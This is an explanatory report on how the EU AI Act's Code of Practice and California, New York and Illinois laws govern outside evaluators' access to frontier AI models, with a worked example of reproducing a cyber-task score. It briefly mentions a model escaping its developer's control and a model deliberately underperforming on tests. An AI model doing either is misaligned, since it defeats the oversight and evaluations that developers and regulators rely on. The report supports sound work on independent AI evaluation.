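# Legal requirements for outside evaluators' access to frontier AI models: the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

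## What it takes to check a reported capability score

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release. In a capability evaluation, the company gives the model tasks in a field such as cyberattack or biological weapons and counts how many it completes. Some tasks are exam questions, and others are long practical problems in which the model works on a computer for hours, writing and running code. The company then publishes the result, usually as a percentage, in a "system card" or "model card" that accompanies the release. Since 2025 the European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have adopted rules that affect whether outsiders may check such results. The rules differ a good deal in how much access they give outsiders, and the most useful question about each is whether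 an outsider could rerun the test and get the same score, or could only read about it.

A developer may choose its safeguards based on a capability score. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards based on the results of its assessments. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice sort risks into tiers, which may be based on capabilities. They proceed with development and release only if they have judged the risks acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A sufficiently wrong score therefore leads to the wrong safeguards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish false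 negatives, where testing misses a dangerous ability, from false positives, where evaluators overestimate an ability. A false negative can result in a model being released with too little protection, while a false positive places unnecessary restrictions on the developer and its customers.

Outsiders want to check a reported score because the developer picks the tasks, runs the model, grades the answers and faces the consequences of a high score. An outside tester has less of a stake (though many depend on developers for access) and may bring methods the company's staff did not think of. Companies' voluntary commitments to outside checks can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on its criterion for replication by third parties. OpenAI committed to working with outside testers "when available and feasible" if it judged that a release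 warranted deeper testing. It made no explicit commitment to have any evaluation replicated unless its own safety advisory group requested a deeper assessment.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model solved 18 of 60 cyber tasks, or 30%. In each task, the model tries to break into a practice computer system. The model had five three-hour attempts at each task, and the developer counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

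### Four kinds of check

The weakest check is document review, in which an outsider reads what the developer has written about the test but has neither the model nor the full test records. A careful reader can notice if the report omits whether the tested version of the model refused harmful requests, leaves out a biological test that the developer promised in its framework, or draws a stronger conclusion than the numbers support. But the reader cannot detect a wrong number. If the developer miscounted and reported 18 of 60 when the true figure was 12, every document will give 18. Charnock and colleagues describe an even weaker form of evidence, a yes-or-no assurance from the developer. OpenAI once attested to METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

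In transcript review, the outside evaluator gets the recorded inputs and outputs of the test, here 300 attempts, and marks them again. This reveals many ordinary errors. For example, a practice server may never have started, so the model had no chance, or the marking program may have rejected a correct answer. The model may have found the solution in a file left on the machine by accident, and the developer credited it with a break-in. Or the model may have refused to take part, and the developer recorded a failure. According to Charnock and colleagues, full transcripts can help to show whether a poor performance reflects a real limit of the model or inadequate testing. But the reviewer sees only the records that the developer hands over. If the developer ran the whole test three times and supplied the transcripts of one run, the reviewer can't tell from them that the other two took place.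 The reviewer also can't learn from transcripts how the model would have done with better instructions.

Reproduction means running the developer's own test again on the same model version, under the same conditions, and getting a consistent result. It can expose a lucky run, one the developer selected from several, a setting the report left out, or a score that came from a different version of the model. But it repeats any flaws in the test's design. Suppose the developer's clumsy instructions produced a score of 30%, when a competent attacker would have got 50%. An outsider who copies those instructions will also get about 30%, and the agreement will look reassuring even though both scores understate what the model can do.

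Only an independent evaluation avoids this problem. The outsider uses its own tasks and its own methods of drawing out the model's ability, so it may find abilities that the developer's test could not. This is the strongest of the four checks for determining whether the model is dangerous, but it is less useful for determining whether the developer's score was right. If the model scores 45% on an outsider's 40 tasks, the developer's 30% may still be accurate for the developer's 60 tasks. A low score from an outsider who had little time or restricted access is weak evidence on either question.

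### What a reproduction needs

To repeat the 60-task test, an outsider would need all of the following from the developer, or the freedom to supply it.

- The same model version. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Models also change in the last weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one that the company eventually deploys. The version must also remain available after newer ones replace it.
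- The test tasks, with the code that runs and marks them. For cyber tasks this includes the practice systems that the model attacks.
- The elicitation method, that is, whatever the developer did to bring out the model's full ability: the wording of the instructions, the tools, any further training, and the "scaffolding", which is software around the model that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again.
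- The settings, such as the number of attempts, the time limit, the degree of randomness in the model's output and the rule for counting a success.
- A computing budget as large as the developer's.
- Enough time to set up the test, run it and deal with whatever breaks.
- Freedom to report the result, including a result that the developer dislikes.

Developers have good reasons to hold back the tasks and code. Biological tasks can contain hazardous information, and tasks that leak into the training data of later models no longer reliably measure those models' capabilities. The tasks and code are also easy to overlook. Charnock and colleagues grade the information a developer might share from minimal to comprehensive, and for internal evaluations the comprehensive grade includes full reports and transcripts of adversarial testing, but not the tasks or the marking code. An evaluator with its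 own tests can do without these, but rerunning the developer's tests requires them.

Elicitation can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the methods covered by the EU Code, including computing time during the test, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code also has signatories include a safety margin in their risk tiers in case testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. A reproduction uses the developer's method unchanged, even if the method is poor. An outside evaluator who improves the method is conducting an independent evaluation and should report it as one.

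The rule for counting a success can greatly change a model's score. Testers call the rule in the example "pass@5", and the Future of Life Institute records pass@5 results among published tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 of solving the task at least once in five attempts. When *p* is 7%, that is about 30%. So if all 60 tasks were equally hard for the model, it would solve about 4 of them with one attempt at each and about 18 with five. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never. Still, an outside evaluator who knew the tasks but not the rule could report a large discrepancy when there was none.

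The same settings determine the running time. Sixty tasks, with five attempts each and three hours per attempt, take 900 hours for one pass if every attempt uses its full time. Running ten attempts in parallel cuts that to 90 hours, just under four days. An ordinary customer account may not allow this, because developers cap how much a user can ask of a model in a given period. Charnock and colleagues note that such caps may prevent statistically significant results. The 90 hours also exclude the time needed to install the practice systems, find out why some of them fail, and rerun the affected tasks. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build scaffolding or repeat failed tests. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

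A second pass need not produce exactly 18 solved tasks again. The EU Code defines reproducibility by consistent results, not identical ones. If the model's true success rate were 30% on every task, repeated passes would solve between 11 and 25 tasks about 95% of the time, so a second result of 14 would be no cause for alarm. Because real tasks differ in difficulty, the proper range is narrower, and an outsider can estimate it only by running the test more than once or by getting the developer's results for each attempt. It would be sensible for the developer and the evaluator to agree on the range before the run, because afterwards each has a reason to prefer a wider or narrower one.

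A confidentiality agreement can protect the tasks, the security details and the company's trade secrets while still letting an outside evaluator publish the score and the test conditions. If the agreement also covers the score, the evaluator can't tell anyone outside the company whether it reproduced the reported result.

### Depth of access, and the version that does not refuse

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of it an outsider can see. With black-box access, the outsider sends requests and reads the outputs, sometimes including the "chain of thought", the working that the model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. White-box access is full access to the internals,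 including the ability to change them and to retrain the model towards goals the evaluator chooses.

Deeper access improves testing. If a model answers a short question correctly 3% of the time, a black-box tester must ask it hundreds of times to measure that figure, while a grey-box tester can often estimate it directly from the output probabilities. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary requests don't. But deeper access also exposes more of the company's intellectual property. Output probabilities, for example, can let a skilled evaluator work out the model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly contain these risks, for example by letting evaluators work through an interface while the model stays on the company's own servers, or by having them work on site.

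The depth of an outsider's access is separate from which version of the model they get. Developers train their released models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A helpful-only version lacks the refusal training. An outsider can have black-box access to a helpful-only version, or deep access to a version that refuses, and repeating a test of dangerous abilities often requires the helpful-only version. The outsider's access has to match what the developer used. If the developer in the example only gave its helpful-only model the tasks and recorded what happened, black-box access to that model is enough to repeat the test, but white-box access to a different version is not. Deeper access mainly helps with independent evaluation, where the outsider is looking for something the developer may have missed.

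Suppose the outsider receives the tasks, the code, the settings and the computing time, but only the released version of the model. It solves 9 of the 60 tasks, or 15%. Luck alone probably doesn't explain this result, since 9 is outside even the generous range given above. The two remaining explanations have very different consequences. The developer may have made a mistake, perhaps by counting broken tasks as solved, so that 30% was too high. Or the developer was right, and the released model scored lower because it refused tasks it could have solved.

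The outsider's own transcripts help a little, because some will contain plain refusals. But a model with refusal training may also stop responding halfway through a task or give a vague answer, which can look just like a lack of skill. Seeing the chain of thought makes the two easier to tell apart, but not with certainty. Another 900 hours with the helpful-only version would settle the matter. If that run gives 17, the developer's figure stands and the refusals account for the difference. If it gives 9 again, the developer needs to explain why its figure was higher.

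A reported score can also understate a model's abilities, which is more worrying for safety. A developer might test only the version with safeguards and publish 15%. Charnock and colleagues mention this practice, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around its safeguards. An outsider with the released version would easily reproduce the 15%, and neither the outsider nor the developer would discover what the model can do without safeguards.

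A helpful-only version is dangerous because a dishonest evaluator could use it to prepare a real cyberattack. That risk is a good reason to vet evaluators and supervise their access, but it does little to justify giving them the released version and treating the result as a check on a score that came from a different version.

### Who does the checking, and whom the rules cover

The rules involve three kinds of outsider. An external evaluator tests the model. An auditor checks whether the developer did what a law or its own published framework requires, and may do this without querying the model. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developer, which may include demanding information and seeking penalties. In the EU this is chiefly the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models. The meaning of "audit" varies. *Frontier AI Auditing*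 (2026) uses "auditing" for rigorous evaluation of systems and practices against standards, together with verification of a developer's safety claims, all with deep access to non-public information. The yearly audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower. It covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, so a company could pass it even if nobody had ever reproduced its reported capability score.

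The EU rules cover more models than the state laws do. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, and the developer's revenue is not a criterion. A company whose model exceeds the threshold may contest the presumption by showing from its capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in another way that it complies with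 the Act.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as the California and Illinois laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The duties most relevant to capability scores, such as publishing a framework and summaries of risk assessments, fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be in the EU's class but is outside all three state laws. Under the state laws, a company with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue of $400 million must produce a basic transparency report, but not a summary of its tests.

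The AI Act and the state laws also cover different harms. The AI Act covers systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition sets no minimum number of casualties. The state laws cover catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control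 of its developer or user.

The EU Code's specified risks include enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, so the score on the 60 cyber tasks is relevant whether the model attacks alone or helps a human attacker. The cyberattack clause in the state definitions covers only attacks that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore treat a test of how well its model helps a human hacker as evidence about systemic risk under the EU Code and, with some justification, leave it out of the catastrophic-risk assessment that it summarises for the states.

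## The EU Code of Practice: outside evaluation before a model is released

### Legal force

The AI Act alone does not oblige a developer to let an outsider test its model. Article 55, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, applies to the "provider" of a model with systemic risk, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The article does not specify who the testers should be. The European Commission's *Recital 114* mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and a company could rely on the word "or" to do all its testing in-house. Recitals also create no duties, though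 they help courts interpret an EU law.

The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments and details them in measures and appendices. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that signs can therefore satisfy Article 55 by following the Code, although according to the chapter, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised European standard is published.

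For the first year the commitments had little force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine providers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Breaking the Code is not itself grounds for a fine, so a signatory that skips the outside evaluation has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complied with Article 55.

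In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and DeepSeek were not listed. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk class, so it has no practical effect yet for many of the smaller signatories.

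A company that has not signed the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and argue that they are adequate. The Commission then assesses those arguments, but neither Article 55 nor the FAQ sets out what they must contain. The company could try to defend purely internal testing with the wording of recital 114. However, the Commission has endorsed a code in which outside evaluation is the normal case, so the company would presumably have to explain what it does instead.

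### The duty to appoint an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories, in addition to running their own tests, to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate the model. The timing follows from Measure 1.2, which requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment at least before it places the model on the market. The signatory must repeat the assessment later if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, but it need not redo the parts that are still sound.

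The duty to obtain outside evaluation applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code specifies four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. An outside test of cyber abilities does not meet the duty for biological weapons, so a new flagship model may need outside evaluation for all four risks, by one organisation or several.

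The evaluators must meet the same scientific standards as the developer's own staff. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what likely misusers of the model could achieve. The appendix requires them to evaluate the model but does not require them to check the developer's evaluation, so an evaluator that runs its own tests and never sees the developer's score meets the requirement. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the appendix does not specify who chooses the tests.

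To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the field of risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it needs. These conditions are general, and a developer could apply them strictly to keep out a critic. However, the developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office.

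A developer may do without an outside evaluator in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. Under Appendix 2, a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also have no other reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable, and must know that model well enough to compare the two. A developer is assumed to know its own models this well, and also a rival's model if it has everything it needs to assess that model in full, including the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained network). If information about the reference model is incomplete, the developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty.

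The new model must meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. First, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date benchmarks that take little effort to run, though the developer may disregard small increases that add no material risk. Third, the developer knows of nothing in the new model's architecture, abilities or safeguards that suggests a material increase in risk.

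A new flagship will usually fail this comparison because companies release flagships that outperform their predecessors, but a smaller or cheaper model will often pass. The developer runs the benchmarks itself, so its own results can determine whether an outsider tests the model. If the developer mistakenly underestimates the new model's ability, it could avoid the outside evaluation that would be most likely to catch the error. The safety margin in Appendix 2 partly addresses this problem because it must also cover measurement error.

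The text seems to prevent companies from using one exempt model to justify exempting the next, slightly stronger one, though an explicit ban would have been clearer. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 describes the "exempted" parts of that assessment as parts that an exempt model has yet to complete. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the exempted parts.

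The other exemption is for a failed search. A signatory may go ahead without an outside evaluator if it could not appoint a qualified one despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it had identified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of an evaluator to the AI Office. The appendix does not define "early". It also does not cover cases in which good evaluators exist but decline, for example because the signatory offered them five days with the wrong version of the model. A call on terms that fall short of the Code's own requirements should hardly count as a genuine search, but no clause excludes it.

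The developer may not undermine the evaluators' tests by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, and that model's score would then mean very little. However, if an evaluator's result contradicts the developer's, the developer cannot go through the transcripts to find out why unless the evaluator agrees. The rule also makes it harder to watch for misuse of a version without safeguards. A developer might therefore make permission a condition of access, which the appendix does not forbid.

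Appendix 3.5 gives the evaluator no right to publish. The Code protects publication by researchers who test a model after its release, but it has no equivalent protection for tests before release. The closest provision is Measure 7.4, which covers the reports that a developer passes to the AI Office. It lets evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. What an evaluator may tell the public before or after the launch therefore depends mainly on its contract.

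### What the evaluator must receive

Appendix 3.5 refers to Appendix 3.4 for outside evaluators' access, information, time and money. Appendix 3.4 also covers the developer's own evaluation teams, so the same standard applies to outsiders and employees, at least on paper.

Evaluators must have "adequate access to the model". Appendix 3.4 says this includes, "as appropriate", access to activations (the values inside the network while it processes a request), gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) and logits (the raw scores behind the probability of each possible next word). The list also includes the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The developer may consider the security risk of deeper access and take protective measures, which include background checks for outsiders who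 might be able to read or alter unreleased parameters.

The words "as appropriate" come before the whole list, so a developer can argue that none of these items is always required. The argument is reasonable for activations and gradients, which many tests do not use, but much weaker for the version with the fewest safeguards. In the Code's glossary, "model" generally includes versions with limited or no safeguards when the subject is risk assessment. Under Appendix 3.4, developers should also pay for work to find and fix refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Withholding the less restricted version would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the test. A developer that never made a helpful-only version does not have to build one, but it would still have to offer the least restricted version it has.

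The appendix lists information for the evaluator: the model specification, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a user's first message), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The evaluator gets the test sets only as appropriate for the risk and the evaluation method. It needs them if the agreed method is to repeat the developer's test, but the developer can argue that they are irrelevant if the evaluator brings its own tasks. The appendix does not mention the program that grades the answers or the scaffolding around the model, but an evaluator could still ask for them because the list is not exhaustive.

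Evaluators must also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code introduces "at least 20 business days" with the words "For example", as a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods. The figure is therefore a guide to what adequate time usually means, though people often read it as a minimum, and Charnock and colleagues at one point call it a requirement. A signatory that gave an evaluator eight days would not have broken a fixed limit, but it would need a reason for treating its case as different from most. The Code also does not specify whether the model must stay unchanged during those days.

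The computing budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. The developer must provide engineering support, including help finding software bugs. It must also ensure there are enough people for the work, but it may rely on an outside team's assurance that its own staffing is adequate.

### "Appropriate", "independent external" and "reproducibility"

Appendix 3.5 entitles outside evaluators to "adequate" access, but the glossary does not define "adequate". It defines "appropriate", the word that limits most of the entitlements in Appendix 3.4. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative" methods. The glossary defines best practices as those that developers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best available. It defines the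 state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

In recital (a) of the chapter, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer could rarely claim to have conclusively ruled out that risk before testing a model more capable than any before it. The recital therefore makes it harder for companies to set their own standard, as they could if best practice were always enough. A habit of giving evaluators one week, for example, would then become accepted and count as best practice.

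An "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition also calls for safeguards such as contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies. It clearly excludes a subsidiary, but is less clear about a small testing firm that earns most of its income from two or three developers, because the glossary doesn't specify what share of income amounts to dependence. A firm that needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model is also under some pressure, even if it never takes a fee.

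The third definition, of reproducibility, is the most relevant to reported scores. Appendix 3.1 requires every evaluation to be reproducible, which the glossary defines as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers can validate the findings. This is close to reproduction in the strict sense, but a developer only has to show that a result can be reproduced. The Code accepts several kinds of evidence for this: a successful rerun by an independent party, a successful peer review, the secure release of enough data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office, or the use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools.

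The glossary joins these options with "and/or", so a developer need not choose the rerun. Peer reviewers usually read a description of the method without rerunning the test. A developer that used a public benchmark and well-known software could argue that anybody could repeat its result, even if no outsider has. That argument is fair if outsiders can also get the model version that was tested, but it doesn't work for a private set of cyber tasks run on a helpful-only model that nobody outside the company has.

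### How the wording changed

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The AI Office and suitable third parties, for example, could do the testing, which would follow AI Office guidance where it existed. One stated purpose was to give assurance to people outside the company. The testing could also include a review of evidence that the developer had collected. The Decoder pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such tests and asked whether the AI Office had the expertise to carry them out.

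The second draft followed in December. It was twice as long as the first and had specific performance indicators, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It also drew the sharpest objection to outside access. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper on the German Bundestag's lobby register, objected to a duty to give external evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access to models and enough time, engineering support and computing budget. It argued that this went far beyond evolving practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict guidelines with security and confidentiality restrictions. The paper's tone and its concern with trade secrets suggest that a developer or an industry body wrote it. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, filed on the same register, called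 the proposed rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous".

The unsigned paper proposed that the Code accept other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws. These are useful for finding weaknesses in safeguards, but they are poor substitutes for an evaluation before release because their results come after the company has decided to release the model. Someone looking for bugs in a public product also cannot check a score that came from a helpful-only version.

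In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reported 336 survey responses on the second draft. The drafters dropped the performance indicators, told readers not to expect them in the final version, and said they had tightened the reporting commitments instead. One of their drafting principles was proportionality, meaning that a measure should suit its aim, be necessary for it and impose no excessive burden. The phrase "suitable and necessary" in the final glossary reflects the same principle.

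The final text of July 2025 omits the phrase "non-restrictive" and gives evaluators "adequate" access, with the items in Appendix 3.4 "as appropriate". Industry also gained the two exemptions, which are absent from the first draft's provision as The Decoder quotes it. But developers still have to provide the time, computing budget and engineering support that the second draft required. *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), by the German industry association Bitkom, called the Code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but warned about difficult risk assessments and heavy paperwork.

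The first draft included a review of the developer's evidence, which has no direct counterpart in Appendix 3.5 of the final text. That review would have brought outside evaluators closer to examining the reported score. They may now receive results from earlier evaluations, but they are not explicitly asked to examine them.

### Security and staff time

Giving outside evaluators access creates security risks such as misuse and leaks. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

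In reply to the security objection, Charnock and colleagues say that other industries let outsiders inspect sensitive systems all the time. Companies there use temporary accounts that expire automatically, give each inspector only the access the job needs, and log every file opened. For the most delicate material, they screen staff and provide supervised reading rooms. More experimental tools, such as secure enclaves (sealed computing environments), could let an evaluator run deep tests without seeing the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues concede that these tools still need to become more efficient and less burdensome for large-scale use. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also argue that accountability and public trust call for tests that go beyond querying the model. Tlaie co-wrote both papers, so they don't independently support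 each other.

The comparison with other industries is persuasive for queries, output probabilities and documents, but weaker for full access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried such access on a closed model, so there was no record of how well the safeguards work. A helpful-only version behind a monitored interface is an easier case, though the ban on storing and analysing test data limits what the monitoring can include.

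The other complaint is that each outside evaluation takes up the time of engineers and security staff, often in the crowded weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using common standards so that the parties don't have to negotiate every term again. Those steps would help with administration, but they would not provide more people who know how to install the practice systems for a cyber test. Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies" in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and smaller signatories may ask the AI Office for support or resources. For frontier companies, a lack of staff is a reason to start the evaluation earlier rather than skip it.

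### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues have tried to define "appropriate" in terms an evaluator could put in a contract. They set out three access levels and match each to one of the standards in the glossary. Each higher level includes everything the level below it offers.

| Level and matching standard | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
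| AL1, "best practice" | Queries to the model, including helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints from training; chain of thought; filters on or off | Assertions about the internal test runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, output probabilities, filter responses | A detailed description of the methods; sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
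| AL3, "more innovative" | Also full access to activations, gradients and logits; retraining towards goals the evaluator sets | Full reports and transcripts; the design of the scaffolding | More than 20 business days |

They base the levels largely on what companies have done. Querying a model before release counts as best practice because several leading developers already allow it. Fine-tuning and output probabilities count as state of the art because developers have at some point offered them to outsiders. The authors consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They acknowledge, however, that they had only public information about current practice and that others may read the Code differently.

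The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they have some problems as a reading of the Code, the most important of which concerns the minimum. Charnock and colleagues present AL1 as the least a signatory may offer, suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, though they add that best practice is not necessarily sufficient for compliance. Under Appendix 2, however, many minor updates need no outside evaluator at all. The duty in Appendix 3.5 applies mostly to models that are materially stronger than their predecessors, and for those, recital (a) points to at least the state of the art. The usual minimum for a new flagship model would then be AL2, based on how Charnock and colleagues themselves match the levels to the Code.

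A developer also may not choose among the glossary's three standards as if they were grades. Each measure must be suitable and necessary, and meeting that test may require anything from accepted practice to a new invention. If only examining the activations could show whether a model was deliberately underperforming, that access would be necessary even though the authors place it at AL3. Appendix 3.4 lists activations and gradients among the things adequate access can include.

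At AL1, the evaluator receives only assertions about the developer's tests. Appendix 3.4 goes further and names past results and test sets. The paper cites that passage, but none of its three levels includes the developer's tasks.

The AI Office could settle these disputes, because signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with any guidance it issues. According to the Commission's FAQ, the guidelines that accompany the Code explain which models and companies fall under the Act and how the Commission will enforce it. What an evaluator should receive is a separate question. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is more likely to answer it, since the Taskforce exists to make signatories apply the Code consistently.

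### The 60 cyber tasks

Suppose the developer that reported a score of 18 out of 60 on cyber tasks has signed the chapter, and the model is a new flagship. Cyberattack is one of the four specified risks and the model is stronger than its predecessor, so the developer must appoint an outside evaluator for cyber before the release. They can agree that the evaluator will repeat the developer's test, in which case Appendix 3.4 supports most of what the evaluator needs.

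The helpful-only version should be available, so the evaluator wouldn't have to work out whether a lower score came from a counting error or from refusals. The 60 tasks are test sets, and the agreed method requires them. The evaluator would have to rely on the list being open-ended to get the marking program, the scaffolding and the exact prompts, and would be wise to have them written into the contract. The computing budget must cover parallel runs and reruns. With ten attempts running in parallel, two complete passes take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. Twenty business days are four weeks, which leaves about 20 calendar days for installing and repairing the practice systems and reading transcripts. With only one week, a single pass would take more than half the time, and any serious fault in the setup would probably end the evaluation.

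If the two passes gave 17 and 19, the evaluator would have reproduced the score. It could announce this only if its confidentiality agreement allowed it.

But the developer does not have to agree to a repeat. It may instead use an evaluator that runs 40 of its own tasks, on which the model scores 45%. That evaluation satisfies Appendix 3.5 but does not show whether the developer's result of 18 out of 60 was right. The developer must still be able to show that its own test is reproducible, either through a favourable peer review or by giving the AI Office enough data, code and methods. The system card can report 30% even if nobody outside the company has run those 60 tasks.

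## The EU Code of Practice: free access for outside researchers after release

Measure 3.5 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues also requires signatories to monitor a model after release, until they retire it from the market. As part of that monitoring, they must let independent evaluators test the model free of charge. Researchers can apply for this access, whereas the developer picks its evaluator for testing before release.

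The monitoring should show whether the model's risks may have become unacceptable and whether the developer needs to update its Model Report, the safety report it gives the AI Office. The measure lists eleven methods as examples, including user feedback, bug bounties, public leaderboards and support for academic research. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method on it. The duty to give evaluators access is in a paragraph separate from the list, so a signatory that runs a bug bounty must still provide that access.

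### What the evaluators get

Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and its chain of thought as available.

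The most capable version may differ from risk to risk. For example, a version tuned for programming could be the strongest at cyberattacks, while another is better at manipulating people.

The model version with the fewest safeguards is the most valuable item, because anyone can buy access to the released version. An evaluator with both can run the same tasks on each and see how much of a low score is due to the safeguards.

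The words "if available" are ambiguous. A developer that hides its model's chain of thought from customers could claim that it is not available. But the words more naturally mean "if the model produces a chain of thought at all." Under another part of the measure, developers may need to monitor hidden chains of thought because third parties can't see them. The chapter's recitals also call for reading each measure in light of its purpose, and an evaluator who saw only what customers see would gain nothing from this item.

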